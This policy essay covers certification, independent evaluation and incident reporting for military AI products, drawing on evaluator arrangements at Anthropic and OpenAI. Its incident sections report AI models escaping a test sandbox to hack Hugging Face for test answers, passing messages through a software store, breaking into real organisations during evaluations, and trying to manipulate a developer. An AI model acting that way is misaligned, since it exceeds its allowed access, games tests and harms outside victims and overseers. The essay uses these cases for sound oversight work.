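Red teaming in AI has come to mean probing a model for harmful answers, whereas in cybersecurity it tests how well an organisation detects and responds to a staged attack. Khlaaf and Myers West think the nearest proper technique to the AI practice is stress testing, which looks for failures at the edges of a system's operating conditions. With either technique, testers can't draw conclusions about safety unless they first specify the harm they are looking for and the setting. Khlaaf and Myers West therefore compare AI testing with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no test for vehicles in general.

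Their table of safety integrity levels shows what a measurable claim looks like. At the lowest level, a safety function may fail in 1% to 10% of the cases when it is needed. At the highest, it may fail in only 0.001% to 0.01%. The assistant's 300 clean trials support a failure rate of about 1%, which is the border between the two lowest levels. To get down to 0.01% by the same method, testers would need about 30,000 clean trials, or 5,000 hours at ten minutes each. (The comparison is rough, since these levels normally describe a protective function such as an emergency shutdown.)

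Khlaaf and Myers West also object that AI companies now both measure risk and decide how much of it is acceptable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who held that in a democracy technologists should only measure risk. Elected representatives and regulators should decide how much is acceptable, with public attitudes in mind. Khlaaf and Myers West object too that the companies justify lower standards by pointing to a race with China, which does not change how often a model fails.

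The best reply to the critique is that an enemy makes some of these numbers meaningless, because a system with a low average failure rate can still be open to an attack that always works. Hazard analysis can't list every such attack on a model that accepts any text, but skilled people trying to break the system can find some of them, as CAISI's testers did with ChatGPT Agent. Some AI red teaming also fits the older definition better than the critique allows. British testers' attacks on OpenAI's safeguards showed whether OpenAI would notice the attackers as well as whether the model would answer them.

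A second reply is that the proper thresholds may come too late. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that agreeing on them can take "years or decades". Armed forces are already using these systems, and a modest certificate that states its limits is better than none. Safety engineers are trying to extend traditional safety cases to general-purpose models, as in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli et al., 2025), although Khlaaf and Myers West object that this work still lacks concrete thresholds.

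These replies justify using red teaming as a source of evidence, but they don't justify certifying a model as "safe" because red-teamers found little. A certificate should make only claims that others can check, such as "Experts with full documentation failed for 200 hours". A consortium can also adopt Starr's division of labour without waiting for a national debate. Its testers would measure how often planted reports get through, and a minister who answers to parliament would set the acceptable rate, on which developers should have no vote.

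Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a safety threshold, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Their argument is partly right for the assistant. The test of usefulness should compare it with people, because if unaided analysts miss three in ten launchers and the assistant misses one in ten, a commander should know that. But the assistant also needs its own limit for dangerous failures, because analysts at ten headquarters make mostly separate mistakes, whereas one well-designed false report could fool all ten copies of the assistant at once.

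### Whether certification excuses what it cannot control

A certificate could meet all these demands and still do harm by making a bad use look respectable. An armed force could cite an "ethical AI" certificate when journalists or legislators question a strike, even though the certifier had not examined the target or the rules of engagement.

Khlaaf and Myers West give the example of an algorithm that the Israeli military reportedly used to estimate the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone data. It did not account for phones that were switched off or children without phones. A certifier could truthfully confirm that such software counted phones accurately, kept good logs and had an off switch. An officer who saw the certificate might then trust the casualty estimate, the part most likely to be wrong.

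However, armed forces do not seem to need a certificate to use AI. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves describe a trend of fielding undertested systems, and Maven was recommending targets long before there was a common standard for certifying it. Withholding a certificate might therefore remove the logs and the off switch without changing the strike. There seems to be no direct evidence on whether armed forces use certified AI more freely than uncertified AI, so the size of the effect is a guess.

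The objection is strongest against certificates for a company or a general-purpose model, because readers can take them to cover almost any use. It is weaker against a certificate for one product in one use, provided the certifier defines that use broadly enough to include the decision at stake. For the phone software, that means comparing estimates of how many civilians were present with later evidence from the ground. If the ministry won't give the testers that evidence, they should refuse the certificate, even if the software counts perfectly.

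The certificate's front page should describe what the testers found and avoid the word "ethical", which many readers will take as approval of the war itself. Every copy should list the uses the certificate does not cover. If the ministry or the developer cites the certificate in defence of one of those uses, the consortium should publicly correct the record, and its founding agreement should give it the right to do so.

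That right is of little use when the operation is secret, because the consortium may never learn that a unit used the assistant to choose targets. If the ministry agreed, a cleared inspector could compare the assistant's logs with the permitted use. A ministry that refuses such inspections can still have its software tested, but the consortium should issue only a test report, not a certificate.

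## Keeping testers and auditors independent

Anyone who certifies AI products must be able to refuse a certificate without losing pay, access or future work. Few assessors of frontier AI can do that today. The developer usually decides what they see, often has a say in what they publish, and sometimes pays them. In classified testing, the problem is instead that one American official both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

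### How assessors lose their independence

In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning Accenture's staff will test Anthropic's newest models from inside the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A harsh report could therefore damage a valuable business relationship. Anthropic said when it announced the choice that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

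A consortium could create that pool by collecting dues and paying assessors a fixed fee, whatever they find. Dues would probably not raise enough money. At the 0.5% of defence sales suggested earlier, members with combined defence sales of $1 billion a year would contribute $5 million, less than the $6 million red-team campaign in the free-rider example. The ministry would have to pay the rest.

If the consortium assigns the assessors, developers can't pick lenient ones, but a newly assigned team may spend its first weeks learning how the developer's systems work. The developer should still be able to object to a specific assessor on stated security grounds.

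A less obvious way for a developer to influence a result is to restrict access. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks can arise much earlier, while the developer is using the model internally. Apollo does this kind of testing, so it gains if developers grant earlier access. But a ministry that worries about what a supplier might slip into a later version also has reason to want early access. A purchase contract can list the minimum access, and the assessor can publish every request the developer turned down. Providing this access takes up engineers' time and increases the risk of a leak.

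Finally, a developer may control publication. It could veto a report entirely, or redact the evidence and leave the conclusions in place. The contract should list the permitted reasons for redaction, set a deadline for requesting it, and give cleared officials the full text. The ministry would then have to protect the full reports from foreign intelligence services.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

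The best evidence that such remedies work comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new licence every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its licence for a false report.

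Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half of the plants and made four changes for them:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000, which was usually less than the cost of taking the measurements properly.
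- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. They found that 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to make such a false report. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the scheme did not simply attract more honest firms.

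The plants' average pollution also fell under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They risked the most from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

Duflo and colleagues made all the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Repeat measurements do little if a plant can keep rehiring an auditor known to be lenient, and auditors assigned at random still can't do the work properly if the fee is too low to pay for it. They also have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own.

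The failure of Gujarat's old auditing system is as useful a lesson for AI as the success of the new one. The old system already had licensing, rotation and the threat of a ban, the remedies people usually propose first, but auditors still filed false reports for the plants that chose and paid them.

### Why random assignment may not carry over

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, and more volunteered than the scheme could use. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model, and fewer still have security-cleared staff, which is one reason the results may not apply to AI testing.

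Suppose a consortium has six qualified assessors. Two have recently consulted for a particular developer, one has a senior employee married to one of the developer's managers, and one has no staff with security clearance. The random draw is between the remaining two, so each will assess the developer about every other year. The consortium couldn't easily ban either of them for bad work, because that would leave only one assessor for that developer.

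AI assessors are also less interchangeable than engineers who sample chimneys, because they may not agree on what to measure, while competent engineers sampling the same chimney should get similar numbers. Gujarat's regulator could have a plant's electricity cut off, but a consortium could have a comparable effect only if the ministry refused to buy the system.

Repeat checks should transfer more easily to AI. Pollution changes from day to day, but testers can store a frozen version of a model and run the same test on it months later. For the assistant that ranks reports of missile launchers, repeating 20% of the 300 planted-report trials would take about ten hours. If the original testers had recorded ten failures as passes, a random recheck of 60 trials would include at least one of the ten about 90% of the time. The assistant may not answer identically every time, so the checkers should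 also inspect the logs. In Gujarat the colleges that did the rechecking were not allowed to audit these plants, so they did not depend on them for business. A university laboratory could do the same for a consortium. An adaptive attack would be harder to repeat because it depends on the skill of the people carrying it out.

### METR at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has unusually broad access at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026),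 but it can require some redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and weaker publication rights.

In the same announcement, Anthropic said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture would have trouble meeting that condition because it receives funding from Anthropic and relies on Anthropic's programming tool.

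The redaction terms soon limited what METR could publish. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to take METR's word for what it means. In a defence consortium, cleared officials could read the redacted evidence, but the other members could not, because they are the competitors Anthropic wants to keep it from.

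METR still published conclusions that Anthropic may not have welcomed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR published its October review of another section of the same risk report five days after the announcement about access, but had done the work under older, weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as "relatively lightweight". They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions. The changes METR made after receiving Anthropic's comments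 were minor and did not affect the conclusions.

Jurkovic and colleagues thought that Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models' abilities were still limited. They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version of its report. After reading them, METR thought that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a ministry that had read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much.

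An earlier case shows why assessors need their own evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found that Anthropic's evidence did not support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because its own tests of the model supported it. It published both its original review and an updated one, so readers can see what changed.

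In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a blog post published a month before the new access began, Gyges (2026) answers "No", arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke its access at will. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. METR's published criticisms are good evidence that these ties have not silenced it, but they can't show whether METR would have been harsher without the ties. Recusal rules would help, but in a field this small they could leave almost nobody to do the work.

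Anthropic's Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but Anthropic can send its evaluators home, which a bank can't do with its supervisors. A law would take away that option. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act in September, a House bill to require outside evaluators inside frontier developers. A ministry could get part of the same protection sooner by making continued access a condition of its contracts.

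### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, named four organisations whose terms of access were narrower than that. The table also draws on the assessors' announcements and on quotations collected by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

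| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its researchers work inside OpenAI | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings published |
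| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Versions of the model from that run, with test and monitoring records | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits it worked under. Apollo will need that right, because it may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must inform OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale,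 told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Insiders often know what an assessor has overlooked, but some will probably keep quiet if they know management will hear about the conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to other employees. Apollo can publish what it is told informally only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This is a reasonable precaution against rumours, and Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

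Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about its terms. Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the cost of computing. Transluce will publish what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. The most serious restriction is that it cannot publish results from internal models, so the public report would have to omit even the worst finding if it came from one. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version, and a ministry buying OpenAI's models should ask for a copy too.

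Goodfire's independence is the hardest to judge. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks like contract work, and relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which counts in its favour. A consortium should still forbid its assessors to discuss being bought by a company while they are examining it and for some time afterwards. This rule would make the work less attractive to start-ups, many of which hope to be bought.

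Even under good terms, a developer can ignore the testers' findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" on their own. Bogen also wants measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the testers find. A defence buyer can write that duty into its contract.

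### Who counts as an auditor

The White House Accord calls for its six signatory companies to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits, and would profit from a rule that required accreditation. Schellman also issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The gap in the Accord is still real, and several remedies are easy to adopt. For example, an assessor can disclose its business ties before starting, and should not examine safeguards it helped design.

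Accreditation means that another body checks the auditor's competence and impartiality. Since July 2025 an international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for firms that audit how companies manage AI, but it does not cover teams that test models by attacking them. The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would certify auditors, but the three developers would then be certifying the people who audit them. A defence consortium could run its own scheme, with officials and outside experts rather than developers making the decisions. Its requirements would have to be modest at first, because a strict initial test might leave it with no assessors. New teams could, for instance, do their first two jobs alongside an experienced one.

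Standard working conditions may be quicker to agree on than licences. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a set of minimum conditions called AEF-1, and Transluce will use it to document the terms it worked under at OpenAI. If every assessor did this, buyers could compare reports without first reading each assessor's contract.

A buyer also needs to know how thorough an audit was. In January 2026, AVERI, a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest requires continuous checking. AVERI suggests that frontier developers in general start at the lowest level and that the most advanced aim for the second in the near term. METR's October review would probably rank low on this scale, since it relied on a document that Anthropic had written.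 A ministry might accept that much assurance for a translation tool but ask for more before buying the ranking assistant. The levels would be less useful if developers could assign their own, so the auditor should state the level and list the evidence for it.

### The NSA as author and judge

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director sets the classified standard for models' hacking abilities and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that this leaves nobody outside able to catch a mistake. Suppose a model counts as a "covered frontier model" if it completes five of ten simulated break-ins. If a fault makes one of the test networks too easy to enter, a model could qualify because of the fault, and the people reviewing the result would answer to the same official as those who built the network. The NSA also does its own hacking,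 which gives it an interest in a lower threshold, because that would mean early access to more models.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) as outside assessors. FFRDCs are non-profit laboratories that work for US agencies and face limits on the work they can do for others. The Federation names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The centres would examine the models, but officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The government already approves cloud services in a similar way.

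Because of the limits on outside work, these centres don't depend on developers' money. They also have cleared staff and secure buildings. Adding an assessor would take time and money, but the Federation of American Scientists considers this manageable because the centres already work under Pentagon contracts.

Those same contracts are the proposal's weak point, since the Pentagon would be both the centres' main customer and the buyer of the AI. One of the four candidates, the Center for Communications and Computing, would hardly separate the two roles, because the NSA sponsors it. Scientists at these centres are unlikely to falsify a result for a sponsor. It seems more likely that the sponsor would never commission an awkward study, or would classify the findings. In early 2026, for example, the Pentagon had no obvious reason to pay for a comparison of Claude with rival models, which might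 have undermined its case against Anthropic.

The government could reduce this dependence by using centres with a different sponsor. Most of the Department of Energy's national laboratories are also FFRDCs, and they already help test models for CAISI. But the agency that sponsors the nuclear weapons laboratories built a safety filter with Anthropic, so the laboratories are not fully independent either. Fixing funding for several years and sending each report to a congressional committee as well as to the sponsor would also help. The Pentagon would then have less control over its own laboratories' work, and more people would see classified findings.

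FFRDCs are a good choice for checking the NSA's tests, as long as the NSA does not sponsor the centre. They are less suitable for judging a product that the Pentagon is rushing to field, or a supplier it wants to exclude. In those cases, a consortium should add a cleared assessor with no defence contracts.

### A checklist for judging an assessor

A buyer can put these questions to any assessor, including a government one:

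- **Who pays, and is it enough?** The ranking assistant's certificate rests on 300 trials of ten minutes each and 200 hours of adaptive attack, or 250 expert hours. At $300 an hour that comes to $75,000, so an offer to do it for $20,000 should worry the buyer as much as the cheap audits in Gujarat.
- **How much of the assessor's income comes from this developer or this ministry?** The international ethics code for accountants treats more than 15% from one publicly listed client, two years running, as a threat to independence.
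- **Who chose the assessor?** If the developer could reject candidates, ask how many it rejected and why.
- **What other ties are there?** They include shares, job offers, talks about a sale, close friendships and earlier work on the safeguards under test.
- **What did the assessor ask to see and not get?** An assessor who can't answer publicly should at least tell cleared officials.
- **Could employees speak to the assessor without their managers knowing?**
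- **Can the developer end the work early?** If it can, the contract should require the assessor to tell the buyer when that happens.
- **Who could cut or delay the report, and for what reasons?** Check that the assessor may disclose redactions, and find out who has read the full version.
- **Did anyone else repeat part of the work?** The checkers should have chosen the sample themselves, at random.
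- **Did the person who set the pass mark also decide who passed?**
- **Has the assessor ever published something that a client disliked?** A new assessor may have had no chance to, so this question matters more for an established one.

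## Incident reports, penalties and measures of success

An assessor examines a product for a few weeks, but an armed force may use it for years, and some failures appear only in use. The consortium will hear of these failures only if somebody reports them. Developers have a reason not to, because a report can lose them a sale. The consortium's written terms therefore have to specify what members must report, how quickly, and what happens to those that don't.

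### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

The most detailed American proposal for military suppliers is the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, from the senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. According to Vincent, the bill would give the Pentagon 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. Those companies would have to:

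- Describe their security practices, including who has access to a model's training and to its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.
- Report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovery.
- Report material vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour within seven days of discovering that the issue is material.
- Certify at least every 90 days that everything they have submitted is still accurate and complete.

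The certification may turn out to be the strongest part. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly lies to the US government to get paid can owe triple damages. An executive who has to sign every quarter therefore has a personal interest in asking each team what has gone wrong. (After a few quarters, of course, the signature could become a formality.)

The word "material" is a weakness, because the seven days start only when the company decides the problem is serious. The threshold is another weakness, because it leaves out small suppliers. The reports would go to the Pentagon, so a consortium would still need its own way to warn other developers.

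The bill does not appear to have advanced since October. A new Congress convenes in January, as Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) notes, and bills that have not passed by then lapse. Its sponsors could reintroduce it or try to attach it to a defence bill. In June, Ronny Jackson of Texas offered a much weaker version in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The amendment has no financial threshold, but it calls only for voluntary guidance from the Pentagon and states that no contractor has to follow that guidance.

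### What to report, and to whom

Existing definitions of an incident are mostly too narrow for a consortium. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. The law firm O'Melveny lists what qualifies: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get round controls. Only the last can qualify before anyone is hurt. The draft Great American AI Act did not require actual harm but left out deceptive models, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

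U.S. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, more usefully defines an incident as any event that materially increases the risk that an AI system will endanger life, health, property or the environment. A consortium could adopt this definition and specify that it covers events both in service and in tests. For the ranking assistant, incidents would then include an invented convoy in the top twenty, a ranking that an analyst cannot switch off, and a test version that connects to a computer outside the test.

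A broad definition of an incident brings in many trivial reports, so the deadlines should depend on how dangerous the incident is. The 72-hour and seven-day figures below come from the Senate bill, and the other figures are suggestions.

| Level | Example | First report | Who hears first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | False convoys are reaching analysts now, or a test model is inside an outsider's network | Phone call within 4 hours | Units using the product, its developer, and the owner of any outside system |
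| Security incident | A thief has copied the model, or someone has altered its data feed | 72 hours | The ministry's security staff and the consortium |
| Serious weakness or behaviour | Testers find a new way to promote planted reports | 7 days | The consortium, and the buyer if the product is in service |
| Minor fault | The log has a gap of an hour, with no effect on the ranking | Quarterly list | The consortium |

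The time limit for reporting should start when any employee first suspects an incident, and the first report can be three sentences long. The consortium should not penalise members for reporting suspected incidents that turn out to be nothing. If a member finds a weakness in a product that is not yet in service, it still has the 60 days in the model membership offer to fix the weakness before purchasing officials hear about it.

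The same duty should apply to testers. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to manipulate a real software developer during a test run by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the model internet access.

Most of a developer's engineers have no security clearance, so classifying an entire report about the assistant would keep it from most of the people who could repair the fault. The reporting unit should describe on an unclassified page what the software did, in which version and with what kind of input. The place, the target and the informants belong in a classified annex. If the input is also secret, a cleared tester has to recreate the fault using invented reports as input, which may take days. Units using the product should not have to wait for that, and can switch to the plain list at once.

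Other members should receive a bulletin within seven days, or within a day in an emergency. It would name the affected component, describe the failure and give members a test to run on their own products, but leave out the developer's name and the military unit. In a group of five developers, members will often guess whose product it was, so the terms should forbid using bulletins in sales pitches.

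Members will also ask for legal protection. According to an announcement on Capitol Releases, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would create a narrow exemption from competition law for AI companies that share threat information in good faith. According to the Congressional Record, Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator, and Banks also offered a measure on such collaboration as an amendment to the defence bill for 2027. An older law gives companies some protection when they share information about cyberattacks, but it was due to expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renewed it, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Utilities and banks wanted it extended to 2035. A false convoy may not count as a cyberattack, so members should promise each other in writing not to sue over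 bulletins sent in good faith.

### A test case: the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a hacking test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems.

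OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a timeline of the incident. In late May an internal team noticed that an agent was using a software store as a message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Axios reports that on-call staff judged it not serious enough to stop the test. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, repaired part of the damage and resumed testing. The models entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. OpenAI linked its own models to the breach on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

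The date by which a member would have had to report depends almost entirely on when the clock starts:

| Clock starts | 72-hour report due | Seven-day report due |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May, taken as the date of the first observation | 3 June | 7 June |
| 27 June, the alert | 30 June | 4 July |
| 5 July, the security incident | 8 July | 12 July |
| 20 July, the link to Hugging Face | 23 July | 27 July |

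If the deadlines run from first suspicion, the consortium would have been told about five weeks before the break-in. If they run from when the company understands how serious the matter is, OpenAI would have met both deadlines by disclosing it on 21 July, ten days after the break-in.

An early report might not have prevented anything. In June it would have described agents leaving notes in a software store, and a busy official could have filed it without following up. But the people who handled the July incident did not know what their colleagues had seen in May, and a reader who saw the May, June and July reports together would have had a much better chance of spotting the pattern. The Warner bill would give all reports about the same incident a single number, and a consortium could do the same.

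The strongest evidence for quick bulletins is that OpenAI's disclosure prompted a competitor, Anthropic, to check its own tests. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reports that it began its review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day, it had found three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into real organisations. The review covered 141,006 test runs. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic reached had noticed anything. Anthropic sent notices on 27 July, three days after finding the incidents, which would have missed the four-hour deadline above. The delay included a weekend, and an attack that ended months ago is less urgent than one in progress, but a victim whose passwords have leaked would still want to be told on the day the incident is found.

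California's law did not require OpenAI to report the breach. A state official told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law expressly excludes safety evaluations. The purpose of the exclusion is sensible, because testers are supposed to provoke bad behaviour and a developer that had to report every instance might test less. A consortium can keep that benefit by exempting behaviour contained within the test environment and requiring a report when anything escapes it.

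The outside investigation had gaps too. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that it had brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check what the models had done, and METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to look into how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked. That period excluded the warning signs in May and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI admitted in its own report that it should have reacted sooner, and it now expects staff to pause a run if they can't rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes. A consortium should still let its investigators choose the period and the questions, including what managers knew.

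### A ladder of responses

A body whose only penalty is expulsion will rarely use it, especially against a supplier the armed forces can't replace, so it also needs lesser penalties.

| Response | Trigger | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Private notice | A late report or a missed repair date | Membership agreement |
| Repair plan, with a retest at the member's expense | A serious finding still open after 60 days | Membership agreement |
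| Suspended certificate and a warning to every buyer | The product is no longer safe for its permitted use | Terms of the certificate |
| Suspension from the consortium | A refused test or a hidden incident | Membership agreement |
| Withheld payment or cancellation | A breach of the testing or reporting clause | Purchase contract |
| Exclusion from new contracts | Repeated or deliberate concealment | Existing procurement law |
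| Fine, or an order to withdraw a model | Breach of a legal duty | A new statute, in most cases |

The ministry can carry out every step except the last without new legislation. American officials can already bar a company from federal contracts, normally for up to three years, if they give notice and let the company reply. They must show that it is not a responsible supplier today, because the law does not allow exclusion as a punishment. After the dispute with Anthropic, a careful official would also record in writing which test or report the decision is based on. A contract can set a payment for each missed deadline, but courts may refuse to enforce one that bears no relation to the buyer's likely loss. Heavy fines therefore need a statute, and so does any power over a civilian model that the ministry does not buy.

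Suspending a certificate shouldn't imply blame. If a new trick fools the assistant, analysts need to stop relying on the ranking that day, even if the developer did everything right. The other steps should depend on conduct. A member that reports its own mistake within the deadline might receive only a repair plan, while one that hides the same mistake goes straight to suspension. This difference has to be large because fines deter little when inspectors catch few offenders, as the earlier penalty calculation showed.

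The ministry will be tempted to exempt an indispensable supplier from the graduated penalties. It could make exemptions harder to grant by requiring a senior official to sign each one and by sending the legislature a list of them. For a supplier the ministry can't drop, withholding part of the payment is a more believable threat than exclusion.

### Whether to put a law behind it

The main argument for a law is that it would cover civilian models, which a purchase contract can't cover. Public investigators can also demand records that an invited assessor never sees. In August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face breach, Axios reported, and California's attorney general has also opened an investigation. A law would bind all competitors at once, which removes some of the reason to cut corners. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration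 to mandate safety standards and independent testing, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026).

Opponents can point out that legislators tend to write definitions to fit the last incident. California's law did not cover the Hugging Face breach. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced on 23 July, citing the breach as an example, would not have required a report of it either. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the bill requires reports only of events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and that it was drafted before the breach was disclosed. A legislature may need years to correct a gap that a consortium could correct at its next meeting.

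Legal penalties can also make people less candid. American pilots can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator if they report an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential scheme run by NASA. A law on AI incidents could protect prompt reports in the same way.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump thinks AI companies should police themselves. The record of unenforced pledges in other industries makes self-policing hard to rely on, but a weak regulator would not be much better. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one proposed framework, warns that a compulsory check before release binds only as far as CAISI has the staff to carry it out. It describes liability for severe harm as the part of the framework that would give the other duties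 consequences, and also the hardest part to turn into a workable rule.

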